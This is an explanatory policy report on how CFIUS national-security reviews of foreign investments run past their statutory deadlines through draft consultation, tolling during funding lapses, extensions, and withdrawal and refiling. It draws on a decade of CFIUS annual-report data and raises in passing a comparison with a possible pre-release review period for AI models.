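# How CFIUS reviews run past their fixed deadlines, and whether a hold on AI model releases would do the same

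## What the law says about how long a CFIUS review may take

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses, and some other foreign investments, for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, clear it on conditions, or send it to the President, who can block it. Federal law gives the Committee a fixed number of days for each step, but many companies wait longer than those days add up to. This is partly because they and the agencies do a good deal of work before the count begins, and partly because a company can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which starts a new count. A law that gave a government a fixed number of days to examine an AI model before its release might lead to similar delays.

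### Who sits on the Committee, and why companies file

An executive order created CFIUS in 1975. Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, amid concern about Japanese firms buying American defense suppliers. It established the Committee itself in statute in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy commercial operations at six American ports. The latest overhaul was the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). FIRRMA widened the range of deals CFIUS may examine and changed the timetable.

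The Secretary of the Treasury chairs the Committee. Six of the other eight members head the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy. The other two are the U.S. Trade Representative and the head of the White House's science and technology office. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or agricultural businesses. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence are nonvoting members. For each deal, Treasury names a lead agency, which negotiates any conditions with the companies. The number of voting members affects timing because any one of them can send a case into the second stage if it still sees a threat at the end of the first.

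The law calls a deal that CFIUS can review a "covered transaction". The oldest kind is a merger or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a U.S. business. FIRRMA added smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake brings some influence or access, such as a board seat or the right to see unpublished technical information. It also added purchases and leases of real estate at ports or near military sites.

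Filing is mandatory only when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in one of those sensitive businesses, or when the business makes certain critical technologies that are subject to export controls. Other buyers and sellers can choose to file in order to get a safe harbor, which means that once CFIUS clears a deal, neither the Committee nor the President will reopen it, with narrow exceptions. CFIUS's annual report to Congress for 2025 gives as examples a material misstatement by the companies and a material violation of the conditions they accepted. A buyer who does not file saves some months, but CFIUS can review the deal at any later date, and the President can order the buyer to sell. Since 2018 the law has also required the Committee to run a process for finding unfiled deals.

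### From acceptance to decision

Companies can submit either a full filing or a declaration, a short form generally of no more than five pages. CFIUS must respond to a declaration within 30 days. Under the U.S. Code, it can clear the deal, ask for a full filing, open a review on its own initiative, or reply that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration. The lawyers Mitchell and Dumbacher (2026), in *CFIUS Un-Tolled*, call that last reply the "shoulder shrug". CFIUS asks for nothing further, but the company has no safe harbor unless it makes a full filing. If it does, the 30 days for the declaration do not count toward the longer sequence that follows.

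The full filing, called a notice, includes the purchase agreement, organizational charts up to the ultimate owner, and personal details of the buyer's directors and officers, including their passport numbers. Treasury staff check that the notice is complete and send it to all the members. Under regulations that Treasury issued in January 2020 (available on govinfo), CFIUS accepts the notice on the next business day, which is day 1. The days companies spend preparing the notice and staff spend checking it do not count.

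The review period then runs to day 45. The Director of National Intelligence must deliver an analysis of the threat the deal poses by day 30, though intelligence staff may start on it before CFIUS accepts the notice. The companies have three business days to answer each follow-up question, unless they ask for longer and the staff agree. If they miss the limit, CFIUS may reject the notice. Many cases end in clearance at this stage. A case goes on to an investigation if a voting member advises that the deal threatens national security and that nothing has yet removed the threat, or if the lead agency recommends an investigation and the Committee agrees. A deal that would give a foreign government control of a U.S. business also goes on to an investigation, unless Treasury and the lead agency jointly determine that it will not harm national security.

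The investigation takes up to 45 more days, to day 90. If the Committee has found a risk, the usual way to clear the deal is a mitigation agreement, which binds the companies to conditions that reduce the risk. The Committee may sign one only if it determines that the conditions resolve its concerns, and it must consider whether they are likely to work and whether the government can verify compliance. Without an acceptable agreement, the companies can withdraw and drop the deal, or the Committee can send a report to the President. The regulations require a report if the Committee recommends a block, cannot reach a decision, or wants the President to decide.

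In extraordinary circumstances the chair can extend the investigation by 15 days, which brings the total to 105. The President then has 15 days to announce a decision, so the process ends by day 120, or by day 105 without the extension. If a Committee deadline falls on a weekend or holiday, the regulations move it to the next business day, so a case can run a few days over these totals.

| Period for a notice | Days | Running total | What it can end in |
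|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 | 45 | Clearance, with or without a mitigation agreement; investigation; referral to the President; withdrawal |
| Investigation | 45 | 90 | Clearance, with or without a mitigation agreement; referral to the President; withdrawal |
| Extension of the investigation, in extraordinary circumstances | 15 | 105 | The same outcomes as the investigation |
| President's decision | 15 | 120 | An order to suspend or prohibit the deal, or a decision not to act, which also gives a safe harbor |

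To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act against national security, and must judge that other laws do not give enough power to deal with the threat. The courts cannot review those findings. Presidents have prohibited 11 deals since 1990, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and two of those orders never took effect. One was President Biden's order prohibiting Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which President Trump reversed after having CFIUS review the case again. A case can therefore continue past the last day of the sequence, although such reversals are very unusual.

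### The timetable before 2018

The law originally allowed less time. The original text, preserved in the U.S. Code (2006), gave the government 30 days from receiving a notice to decide whether to investigate and 45 days to complete the investigation. The U.S. Code (2017) still had both periods, followed by 15 days for the President, for a total of 90 days. It did not yet provide for declarations or allow the Committee to extend an investigation.

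FIRRMA lengthened the review from 30 days to 45, left the investigation at 45, and created the 15-day extension. The maximum time the Committee could take before a case reached the President therefore rose from 75 days to 105. The deadline for the intelligence analysis moved from day 20 to day 30. Despite the longer review, companies were still refiling in 2025.

### Two ways the law itself moves a deadline

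The first is the 15-day extension. The head of the lead agency, or that agency's deputy head, must sign a written request that describes the extraordinary circumstances "with particularity", and only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of the Treasury can grant it. An investigation can have only one extension. The text on govinfo defines extraordinary circumstances broadly, as any case in which the chair considers more time necessary because of a force majeure event (an outside event beyond anyone's control) or "to protect the national security of the United States". Every case that reaches this stage is about national security, so the second ground could fit almost any of them, which leaves the need for senior officials' approval and the one-extension rule as the real limits.

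The second is tolling, which pauses the count of days and later resumes it where it left off. FIRRMA added a clause that tolls every deadline for reviews and investigations during a lapse in appropriations, when Congress has not passed the funding that an agency needs to operate. The President's 15 days are set in a different subsection, which has no such clause, so on the wording alone they would keep running. The companies' deadlines do not pause either. HSF Kramer's *Current funding lapse injects timing uncertainty to acquisitions/investments subject to CFIUS jurisdiction* (2025) quotes a regulation that tolls only deadlines "imposed on the Committee". Ervine, writing for deal lawyers during a lapse in 2026, noted that all the requirements on the filing companies stayed in force.

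Tolling became important in the winter of 2025–26, when funding lapsed three times. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) dates the first lapse, which affected the whole government, from October 1 to November 12, 2025. A short partial lapse began on January 31, 2026. The third ran from February 14 to April 30 and, at 76 days, was the longest pause in CFIUS's history. According to CFIUS, the three lapses stopped its deadlines for more than 120 days. That is as long as the whole statutory sequence, including the President's decision, though only a case open during all three lapses was delayed that long.

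The third lapse was in the funding of the Department of Homeland Security, one of the nine members, yet CFIUS stopped counting days for every case before it. The statute refers to "a lapse in appropriations" without naming an agency, and the Committee treated one unfunded member as enough to stop the count.

According to Freshfields' *CFIUS Review Resumes Following DHS Funding* (2026), each case had as many days left after April 30 as it had on February 14, so a review with 15 days left had a new deadline of May 15. During the pause, the agencies kept analyzing the notices they had already accepted, though more slowly than usual, and Mitchell and Dumbacher report that they even cleared some cases. The pause therefore gave the agencies extra time to work on those notices without counting it toward any deadline. CFIUS accepted no new filings for 76 days, so a queue built up.

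Freshfields expected the queue to last through the summer, push more notices into the investigation period, and lead to refiling in some cases that needed mitigation. That forecast seems to have been about right. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026), written in August, found that reviews had generally become faster in the first year of the new administration, but that the gains had since stalled or reversed in certain cases, especially those with mitigation. It listed the long lapse first among the causes.

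To speed up its reviews, CFIUS also reportedly adopted an internal "shot clock" in 2026, a procedure for passing slow cases up to more senior officials. The statutory periods are unchanged, and Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) cautions that the procedure does not appear in any public rule and gives companies no enforceable deadline.

### Clock time and elapsed time

Clock time counts only the days on which a statutory period was running, while elapsed time counts every day from the first draft of the filing to the final decision. The review with 15 days left on February 14 had used 45 days of clock time by May 15. Its elapsed time was 121 days, including the 76 days of the lapse, plus whatever time the companies and the staff had spent on the notice before day 1.

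Official figures mostly leave out tolled days. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) notes that this is true of the 2025 averages, which were 45.4 days for a review and 82.8 days for cases that closed in the investigation period. The rule about weekends and holidays probably explains why the review average is above the 45-day limit. CFIUS also reports that it cleared 67 percent of deals within the 30 days for a declaration or the first 45 days for a notice, again excluding tolled days. These figures are a fair measure of whether the agencies met their deadlines but a poor guide to when a deal can close. Morgan Lewis advises companies to write their contracts around elapsed time.

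Tolling and the 15-day extension each give a case a new legal deadline. An informal extension adds time by delaying or restarting the review, without changing the time the law allows for it. If the staff comment on a draft for a month before CFIUS accepts the notice, the 45-day review starts a month later. If a company withdraws its notice on day 85 with the Committee's approval and files again, the regulations treat the second filing as a new notice, with a new day 1 and another 90 days before any extension. In both cases, CFIUS can meet every statutory deadline while the company waits a month or more longer than the statute would lead it to expect.

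## Consultation before the clock starts

A company that wants CFIUS to clear a deal typically shows the staff a draft of its notice before filing it. The law does not require this, but the regulation on notices, which FindLaw reprints, encourages companies to consult the Committee in advance and, "in appropriate cases", to send a draft at least five business days before they file. Under the regulation, these contacts do not count as filing a notice, so the statutory period does not start while the staff review a draft, however long they take. Competition authorities that review mergers have a similar stage, called pre-notification.

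### From first draft to day 1

The companies' lawyers assemble the notice and its exhibits, share a draft with Treasury and discuss it with the staff. For real estate deals, a rule in FindLaw's *Beginning of 45–day review period* requires the Staff Chairperson, the Treasury official who handles filings, to send any draft promptly to every Committee member. The agencies can therefore start reading about a deal before the review period begins.

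The staff send written comments listing what is missing or unclear, and often ask for more information. The companies then revise the draft, and the regulation sets no deadline for the revision. If the changes are large, the companies may send a second draft. Once they think the notice is ready, they certify that it is accurate, pay the filing fee and submit it formally.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the 45-day review starts when the chair accepts the notice, not when the companies submit it. Before then, the staff must check the notice, circulate it, and either confirm that the fee has arrived or waive it, according to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Frequently Asked Questions*. Treasury adds that the time this takes depends partly on whether the companies submitted a draft first, which suggests that those who skip the draft should expect a longer wait.

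### What makes a notice incomplete

Treasury lists four common defects:

- an unclear account of what each company makes or sells
- an unclear description of the deal and the entities in it
- missing addresses or coordinates for the American business's properties
- a missing or incorrect certification

Guidance on the CFIUS website lists other reasons a notice can be held up. The organizational charts may have gaps, or the companies may have left out side agreements, annual reports, details of government contracts or certified English translations. The notice must also include personal details for the buyer's directors and officers and for every individual who owns 5 percent or more of it. The fee can delay even a complete notice because payments often take several business days to clear, so CFIUS suggests paying while the notice is still a draft.

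The same guidance also lists documents that the regulations do not require but that CFIUS often requests before a review starts. These include the buyer's governance documents, the slides that the American business showed to investors, and a history of how the deal came about, including which side made the first contact. CFIUS describes this material as relevant to its review of the deal's effects on national security. Requesting it therefore goes beyond checking that a form is complete, and the agencies do some of the work meant for the 45 days before those days begin.

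### The 10-business-day rule

Since the 2018 overhaul, the law has given CFIUS 10 business days from receipt to comment on a draft notice, or to comment on or accept a formal one. If it finds either one incomplete, it must explain in writing everything material that is missing.

The time limit applies only if the companies stipulate that their deal is a covered transaction and describe the basis for that statement. The duty to explain what is missing applies either way. Companies that stipulate give up the right to challenge a finding that CFIUS has jurisdiction, but the stipulation does not bind the Committee or the President. Giving up that right matters little in an outright takeover, because jurisdiction is rarely in doubt. A buyer taking a small stake may have a real argument that the deal is not covered, and has to choose between keeping that argument and getting a deadline.

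The rule also does not cap the length of consultation. CFIUS can satisfy it with comments alone, and each new submission starts another 10 business days. The law does not limit the number of rounds, and it does not treat a notice as accepted if the Committee misses the deadline. The main pressure on the Committee is a duty to report to Congress. If its average response time exceeds 10 business days, it must explain the causes and what it plans to do about them.

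### Waits before and after 2018

Companies waited much longer in 2017. Mondaq's *Deals are generally approved, but reviews are often taking longer*, a 2017 article for investors, put the usual wait for comments on a draft at two to three weeks, and sometimes a month or more. CFIUS then took another few days to a week to accept the formal notice. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reported in its *CFIUS YIR 2017* that it dealt with CFIUS for "often well in excess of a month" before a case officially began, and attributed much of the delay to the number of cases.

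That number had been rising for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CFIUS reviewed 111 transactions in 2011 and 172 in 2016, while its assigned staff grew only from 82 to 91. The load per person rose from about 1.4 cases a year to 1.9. Notices jumped again in 2017, to 237. Reviews had to end within 30 days, so the easiest way for overloaded agencies to gain time was to accept notices later.

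Congress cited GAO's growth figures in the opening findings of the 2018 Act, reproduced by the United Nations trade and development body (UNCTAD) as *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018). The findings do not mention the wait for acceptance, but the Act has a separate section on the acceptance of notices, and a limit on response times is an obvious answer to the complaints of 2017.

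Skadden's *An Update On CFIUS During The Pandemic* (2020) noted that CFIUS had "greatly reduced delays" between draft notice and acceptance before COVID-19. It is hard to tell how much the 10-day rule contributed, because its implementing regulations took effect only in February 2020. The longer review may also have helped. The number of notices hardly changed between 2018 and 2019, but investigations fell from 158 to 113, which would have freed some staff time.

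Covington's *Update on CFIUS Developments* (2019) told companies to allow five to six months from signing a deal and starting to plan the filing until CFIUS finished. A full review and a full investigation together take about three months, so two or three months of that estimate fell outside them. That gap is large, even though lawyers have reason to be cautious in such estimates.

Skadden reported that in the spring of 2020, during the pandemic, CFIUS kept reviewing the cases it had already accepted but became noticeably slower to accept new ones. Lawyers expected the same slowdown after the government shutdown of late 2025. Laura Black, a White & Case partner who once worked at CFIUS, said in Foreign Investment Watch's *Impact of the shutdown* that the Committee may "stagger acceptance in order to manage work". By delaying acceptance, short-staffed agencies can meet every deadline on their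 open cases while other companies wait longer for day 1.

### What the 2025 averages leave out

For notices filed in 2025, CFIUS took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft and 3.44 business days to accept a formal notice, both well under the limit. Together these come to less than two weeks, compared with the 2017 estimates of roughly two and a half to four weeks. The draft average covers drafts with and without a stipulation, so it doesn't show whether companies that declined to stipulate waited longer.

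These averages measure how fast the staff respond, which is only part of the time before day 1. They leave out the weeks companies spend writing the first draft and revising it after comments, as well as days during funding lapses, when deadlines pause. They also do not show how many rounds of comments a case went through or how long those rounds took in total. CFIUS publishes no median or range for either figure, so the averages could hide a few very slow cases.

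The dates below come from an invented example, because CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including drafts. The first column uses the 2025 averages, rounded up to whole business days. In the second, the companies stipulate and send two drafts, and CFIUS takes the full 10 business days each time. Both columns assume the companies need two weeks for each revision.

| Step | One draft, average response times | Two drafts, responses at the limit |
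|---|---|---|
| Companies send the first draft | March 3, 2025 | March 3, 2025 |
| CFIUS sends comments | March 11 | March 17 |
| Companies send a second draft | – | March 31 |
| CFIUS sends comments on it | – | April 14 |
| Companies file the formal notice | March 25 | April 28 |
| CFIUS accepts the notice (day 1) | March 31 | May 12 |
| Review ends (day 45) | May 14 | June 25 |

In the first case, day 1 comes 28 days after the first draft, and the companies account for half of that wait. In the second case, it comes 70 days after the first draft, which is longer than the review, even though CFIUS has met every deadline. Neither total includes the time spent writing the first draft.

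### Declarations that lead to a notice

Some companies add to the wait by filing a declaration first. Its 30-day period also starts after submission, when the Staff Chairperson passes the declaration to the Committee, according to the regulation at FindLaw. Morgan Lewis reports that this took an average of 6.87 calendar days in 2025, up from 4.2 in 2024. CFIUS counts those days from when the declaration was complete, so the average excludes any time spent supplying missing information. The 10-business-day rule covers only notices.

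If CFIUS then asks for a notice, the companies have used up more than a month and still have the longer filing ahead of them. The regulations bar companies from filing a notice while a declaration on the same deal is pending. If the companies in the example had submitted a complete declaration on March 3, CFIUS would, at the average pace, have asked for a notice on April 9. Even if they had a draft ready that same day, day 1 of the review would have been May 7 instead of March 31.

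CFIUS asked for a notice after 36 of 140 declarations (26 percent) in 2025, up from 17 of 116 (15 percent) in 2024. In another 11 cases in 2025 it replied that it could not reach a conclusion, so about a third of that year's declarations ended without clearance. The rise is not necessarily a trend, since CFIUS asked for a notice even more often in 2022, after 50 of 154 declarations (32 percent).

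The agencies have few other ways to get more time on a declaration. Where filing is mandatory, the law forbids CFIUS to suggest that companies withdraw and resubmit a declaration, except to correct material errors or omissions. If 30 days are not enough, CFIUS would naturally ask for a notice, which adds up to 90 days.

The short form, called a declaration, is still quicker for a simple deal. CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations in 2025 and took about 37 days on average to answer a complete one. Declarations have no filing fee. Morgan Lewis advises companies to use one only when the facts are simple and a request for a notice would not disrupt the deal. When the buyer's ownership is complex or the agencies are likely to want conditions, the firm considers a notice the more realistic starting point.

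### Whether consultation saves time

The best reason to work on a draft is that problems have worse consequences after day 1. CFIUS can reject a notice that is incomplete or contradictory, and the companies then have to start again. The three-business-day limit on answers also starts to apply, and some questions are hard to answer that fast. The U.S. Treasury warns, for example, that CFIUS often asks for the identities of an investment fund's limited partners (the outside investors who supply its money), even if the fund has promised them confidentiality. A buyer asked this at the draft stage has time to consult its investors. If the agencies have their answers by day 1, they may be able to finish within the review, without an investigation.

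CFIUS says that early information can often reduce later questions, which is plausible, but it publishes no figures to support this. In 2025, companies filed 207 notices and CFIUS rejected only three. Good drafts may be the reason, but there is no published rejection rate for companies that skipped the draft, so the benefit is hard to measure.

The case against consultation is that it has no deadline and the agencies decide when it ends. A company that has answered every comment may get more. It could file formally and insist that its notice is complete, but few companies would want to begin a national security review with a dispute over paperwork. Many of the agencies' requests also go beyond what the regulations require. A company that agrees to them in effect gives the agencies extra review time, which the published length of reviews doesn't include.

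For a complicated deal, a few weeks of consultation are probably worth it, since a single investigation can take longer than the time given for the whole draft stage in the first column of the table. The objection about hidden time is still strong, but CFIUS could easily meet it by reporting the average number of days between receiving a first draft and accepting the notice. It already knows both dates for each case.

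### The Known Investor Program

Treasury is trying to move some of this work to before a company files anything. It announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025 and ran a pilot that year. Foreign investors who choose to take part give CFIUS detailed information about themselves in advance, so that staff do not have to collect it all once a deal comes in. Treasury aims to create a "fast track" for investors from allied and partner countries. *Treasury Issues Request for Information on CFIUS Known Investor Program* described the program as still under development and invited public comments until March 18, 2026.

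Whether the program shortens elapsed time depends on when the investor does the work and how often it buys. A fund that makes several American investments a year could explain its ownership once and reuse the answers, which would save time on every later deal. Even for a single deal, the work causes no delay if the investor finishes it before finding a target. But if an investor joins only when it has a deal in hand, the program adds another stage before the draft notice. The investor also cannot use the program to answer questions about the American business, such as its technology or government contracts, because the answers depend on the target.

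Morgan Lewis calls the pilot a policy signal and not yet a measurable shortcut. The firm found no generally available fast track in the 2025 annual report, no easier standard of analysis and no safe harbor for participants. The existing averages will not help much in judging the program later, because staff may comment on drafts and accept notices faster when investors hand over their information months in advance, even if those investors spend just as long on the process overall. A fair test would compare participants with similar investors outside the program and count the time each spent on CFIUS's questions, from the first request for information to the final decision.

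## How withdrawing and refiling a notice restarts the clock

Once CFIUS accepts a notice, the agencies can no longer gain time by commenting on drafts. If they need more time than the statute allows, the companies can withdraw the notice with CFIUS's approval and file a new one for the same deal, which restarts the 45-day review.

### From the request to a new day 1

Companies ask to withdraw a notice by writing to the Staff Chairperson and giving their reasons. Under the regulation reprinted in FindLaw's *Withdrawal of notices* (2025), they can ask at any time before the government has finished with the case, even after the deal has reached the President. Treasury officials told auditors that some companies withdraw at that point to avoid a presidential decision, according to GAO's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018).

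The Committee decides on the request, and Treasury must promptly inform the companies of the decision in writing. Under the regulation, such requests "will ordinarily be granted". It lists no grounds for refusal and sets no fixed deadline for the decision.

If the Committee agrees to a withdrawal, the Staff Chairperson can set a date by which the companies must refile. The Chairperson can also arrange to track what they do with the deal in the meantime, and can impose interim protections against specific risks the agencies have already found. The regulation requires each of these only "as appropriate". Interim protections matter most when the buyer already owns the American business, because a withdrawal then leaves the buyer in control with no review under way.

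Under the *Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007* (FINSA), companies that ask to withdraw a notice can still discuss a possible refiling with CFIUS or any of its members. No statutory period runs during talks held between the two notices. When the companies refile, the staff check and circulate the new notice as they did the old one, and CFIUS accepts it on a new day 1.

### Fees and repeated refilings

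Companies usually pay no second fee when they refile, so a company that refiles only to get more time gets a new set of deadlines for the original fee. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refilings* (2020), a second fee is due only if the Committee has to consider new information because the deal has changed materially or because the companies gave it materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The Staff Chairperson must tell the companies in writing if either exception applies.

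The withdrawal regulation does not limit how many times companies can refile or the total time CFIUS can spend reviewing one deal's notices. Some companies have refiled more than once. GAO mentions a semiconductor deal whose parties refiled several times before the President blocked it in 2017.

The rules for declarations are stricter. Companies cannot submit a second declaration for the same or a substantially similar deal unless the Staff Chairperson approves, according to FindLaw's *Rejection, disposition, or withdrawal of declarations* (2025). The declaration rules also ban suggesting that companies refile a mandatory declaration to gain time, which the regulation on withdrawing notices does not.

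### A full new cycle or only an investigation

Practitioners say a refiled case can go through a new review and, if necessary, a new investigation, which together last up to 90 days. They say it can also restart at the investigation stage, which lasts up to 45 days.

Official texts support the view that refiling restarts the full 90 days. The regulation treats the refiled notice as a new notice, with no exception for cases CFIUS has already investigated. GAO wrote in 2018 that the review "begins again" after a refiling and that the Committee then had another 75 days, the full total at the time.

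The withdrawal regulation doesn't provide for skipping the review, but the agencies can get much the same result by keeping it short. A review can last at most 45 days, and the 45 days for an investigation start whenever the investigation does. If the agencies found a threat the first time, they could confirm that finding and open an investigation soon after accepting the new notice. The agencies therefore probably decide case by case whether to shorten the restart, and companies have no right to it.

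### An example in dates

In the invented deal from the section on consultation, CFIUS accepted the notice on March 31, 2025, after a single draft. Suppose the agencies find a risk and open an investigation, and the two sides are still negotiating a mitigation agreement in late June.

| Step | Date | Day of the current notice | Day since first acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS accepts the first notice | March 31, 2025 | 1 | 1 |
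| Review ends and an investigation follows | May 14 | 45 | 45 |
| Companies ask to withdraw | June 24 | 86 | 86 |
| Committee approves the withdrawal | June 26 | 88 | 88 |
| Companies file a new notice | June 27 | – | 89 |
| CFIUS accepts the new notice | June 30 | 1 | 92 |
| Second review ends and a second investigation follows | August 13 | 45 | 136 |
| CFIUS clears the deal with a mitigation agreement | September 26 | 89 | 180 |

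CFIUS met every deadline, because the first notice never reached its 90th day and the decision on the second came on day 89. A statutory period was running on all but three of the 180 days, so most of the delay fell within the two notices' statutory periods. Counting from March 3, when the companies sent their first draft, the process took 207 days, or nearly seven months.

If the agencies had cut the second review short and opened an investigation on July 1, they would have had to finish by August 14, day 137. The case could also have run longer. The second investigation could probably have had its own 15-day extension, because the limit is one extension per investigation. A third notice could have added another 90 days.

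### The reasons CFIUS gives

In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS describes two situations in which companies withdraw and refile. In one, they cannot resolve all of the Committee's concerns in time and want longer to answer questions or negotiate a mitigation agreement. In the other, the terms of the deal have changed so much that it needs a new notice.

Restarting the review makes sense when a deal has changed, because the agencies have to assess something new. But CFIUS indicates that companies more often refile because talks are unfinished at the deadline, even though the deal and its risk have not changed. Most of the withdrawals in 2025 came after CFIUS had told the companies that their deal posed a national security risk, and the companies then asked for more time to consider CFIUS's terms.

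That account presents the extra time as something the companies want. By law, the request must come from the companies, so it does not show who first suggested it. A company may ask because it needs two more weeks with its lawyers, or because the agencies have told it they will not be ready by day 90. The annual report does not distinguish between these cases.

### Abandonment, rejection and the 15-day extension

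Companies also withdraw a notice when they abandon a deal. CFIUS says they may do this for commercial reasons, because they do not want to accept its conditions, or because it has decided to send the case to the President. The request and approval process is the same, but the companies do not file a new notice.

After companies say they are abandoning a deal, CFIUS may track it or keep interim protections in place until they have actually dropped it. In 2025 Treasury attached such conditions when it approved five abandonments, and in two other cases CFIUS signed mitigation agreements to address remaining risks.

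CFIUS can decide on its own to reject a notice if the notice is incomplete or contradictory, the companies answer questions late, or the deal changes materially. A material change is also one of the reasons companies refile, so those that change their deal during a review have a reason to withdraw before CFIUS rejects the notice.

The 15-day extension keeps the same notice open. It adds far less time than a refiling but is much harder to get, because it requires extraordinary circumstances and the approval of senior officials. Companies give their own reasons for a withdrawal, and the Committee normally approves it. This may help explain why CFIUS extended only eight notices filed in 2025, while companies refiled 51.

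| Action | Who decides | What happens to the notice | Time it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw and refile | CFIUS, at the companies' request | A new notice replaces it | Up to 90 days, plus any gap between the notices |
| Withdraw and abandon | CFIUS, at the companies' request | The case ends without a new notice | None |
| Rejection | CFIUS | The case ends unless the companies file again | A new cycle if they file again |
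| Extension | Treasury, at the lead agency's request | It stays open | 15 days |

### Withdrawals before the 2007 reform

A regulation that predates the current rules, *Withdrawal of notice* in the Code of Federal Regulations, let companies ask to withdraw a notice at any time before the President announced a decision, and the Committee ordinarily agreed.

GAO's *Defense Trade* (2005) found that CFIUS was using withdrawals to avoid opening investigations. From 1997 through 2004, CFIUS received 470 notices covering 451 acquisitions and opened only eight investigations. Treasury officials worried that news of an investigation could lower a company's share price and discourage foreign investment. A completed investigation also had to go to the President, so before opening one, Treasury wanted nearly the same evidence the President would need to block a deal. The Defense Department objected that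 the 45-day investigation was meant to establish whether that evidence existed.

The Committee's guidelines required agencies to raise concerns by day 23 of what was then a 30-day review. One Defense official said that analysts had between three and ten days to study a deal. When agencies needed longer, the Committee generally suggested that the companies ask to withdraw their notice. The companies had a strong reason to agree, because the Committee could open an investigation if they declined.

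Companies refiled 19 times over those eight years. When the buyer had not yet completed the purchase, the gap between withdrawal and refiling ranged from zero days to four months. In two cases where the buyer already owned the business, the gaps were nine months and a year, and concerns about export controls remained unresolved during that time. A buyer has little reason to hurry once it owns the business.

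GAO also found two completed acquisitions whose buyers had withdrawn their notices and had not refiled. One buyer had withdrawn for the second time four years earlier, with questions still open. The other had bought an internet backbone company, which carries long-distance internet traffic. The Committee had let that buyer withdraw more than two years earlier because the Committee was busy with another prominent case.

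Treasury disputed these findings on behalf of the whole Committee. It quoted guidelines stating that withdrawal was "not a means to extend the time frames set by the statute" and that only the companies could request it. Treasury also said it had followed both unfinished cases and decided that refiling was unnecessary. It added that the President could still act against either deal because CFIUS had cleared neither.

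GAO replied that guidelines are not evidence of what officials did. In five cases, letters requesting or approving a withdrawal cited the government's need for more review time. GAO examined only nine cases closely and chose some because they involved withdrawals, so its sample cannot show how common the practice was. But the letters show that the Committee approved withdrawals for the purpose its guidelines ruled out, which is hard to reconcile with Treasury's account.

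Withdrawals also kept Congress uninformed. The President had to report to Congress only after deciding a case. Companies withdrew in six of the eight cases that CFIUS investigated, so only two cases in eight years led to a report.

### What Congress changed in 2007

GAO suggested merging the review and the investigation into a single 75-day period, which would have given the agencies more time without the stigma of an investigation. Treasury opposed this, arguing that most cases did not need the extra 45 days and that a longer process might discourage companies from filing. GAO also suggested requiring interim protections, refiling deadlines and a tracking process whenever a company withdrew its notice of a deal that it had already completed or planned to complete before CFIUS finished.

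Congress took up the second suggestion. The bill in the House Committee on Financial Services' *National Security Foreign Investment Reform and Strengthened Transparency Act of 2007* (2007) contained all three safeguards for withdrawn notices. FINSA, the law Congress passed, has a section on tracking, and GAO's 2018 report cites the resulting duty to track what companies do with a deal before they refile. The current regulation includes all three safeguards. They address the risk that a company will withdraw and never refile, but they do not stop companies from withdrawing to gain time.

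The House bill would also have let the President, or two-thirds of the Committee members involved in a case, extend an investigation by up to 45 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Exon-Florio Foreign Investment Provision*, the Senate substituted its own text, which the House accepted. FINSA kept the two separate periods and provided no extension, so until 2018 agencies that needed more time on an accepted notice had to rely mainly on refiling.

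FINSA allowed CFIUS to close an investigation itself and report the result to Congress, which removed one reason for avoiding investigations. Investigations have since become routine, and companies now withdraw later in the process. They withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025, and 58 of those were already under investigation. In 2005, GAO described refiling as a way to avoid an investigation, but now it mostly gives a case more time after the investigation has begun.

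### Refiling and workload in 2018

GAO returned to the subject in 2018, when the number of cases was growing much faster than the staff. A Treasury official said refilings added to the work because the Committee must review a deal each time the companies submit it. A second review presumably takes less effort than the first, but it still occupies staff who could be working on other cases. A refiling that gives overloaded agencies more time on one deal may therefore make it harder for them to meet their deadlines on others.

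Even so, most officials from the member agencies did not want longer statutory periods. They told GAO that they almost always finished on time, and that refiling gave them flexibility in the few cases that needed longer. Some of the outside experts GAO interviewed preferred formal changes, such as more time for complex deals or a pause in the clock while companies gathered information. They thought these would leave businesses less uncertain than refiling did.

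Officials' claim that CFIUS meets its deadlines depends on how they count refiled cases. A Treasury official told GAO that CFIUS had almost always given companies an answer within the required period, but the official included cases in which companies had refiled to get more time.

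## What the annual reports show about withdrawals, refilings and investigations

CFIUS does not publish how long deals take from the first notice to the final decision. Its annual reports to Congress count notices, so when companies withdraw and refile a notice, the deal appears as two cases, each with its own 90 days. The reports also show how often companies refile, and subtracting refilings from total notices gives a fair estimate of the number of deals.

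### Ten years of notices

CFIUS published the counts in this table in its report for 2025. The last two columns show investigations and withdrawals during an investigation, each as a share of notices.

| Year | Notices | Investigations | Withdrawals during investigation | Investigations per notice | Withdrawals during investigation per notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | 21 | 46% | 12% |
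| 2017 | 237 | 172 | 70 | 73% | 30% |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 64 | 69% | 28% |
| 2019 | 231 | 113 | 30 | 49% | 13% |
| 2020 | 187 | 88 | 28 | 47% | 15% |
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 72 | 48% | 26% |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 87 | 57% | 30% |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 57 | 55% | 24% |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 58 | 55% | 28% |
| Total | 2,263 | 1,261 | 536 | 56% | 24% |

Companies withdrew only 19 notices during the review period in those ten years, less than 1 percent of the total. Nearly all withdrawals therefore come during an investigation.

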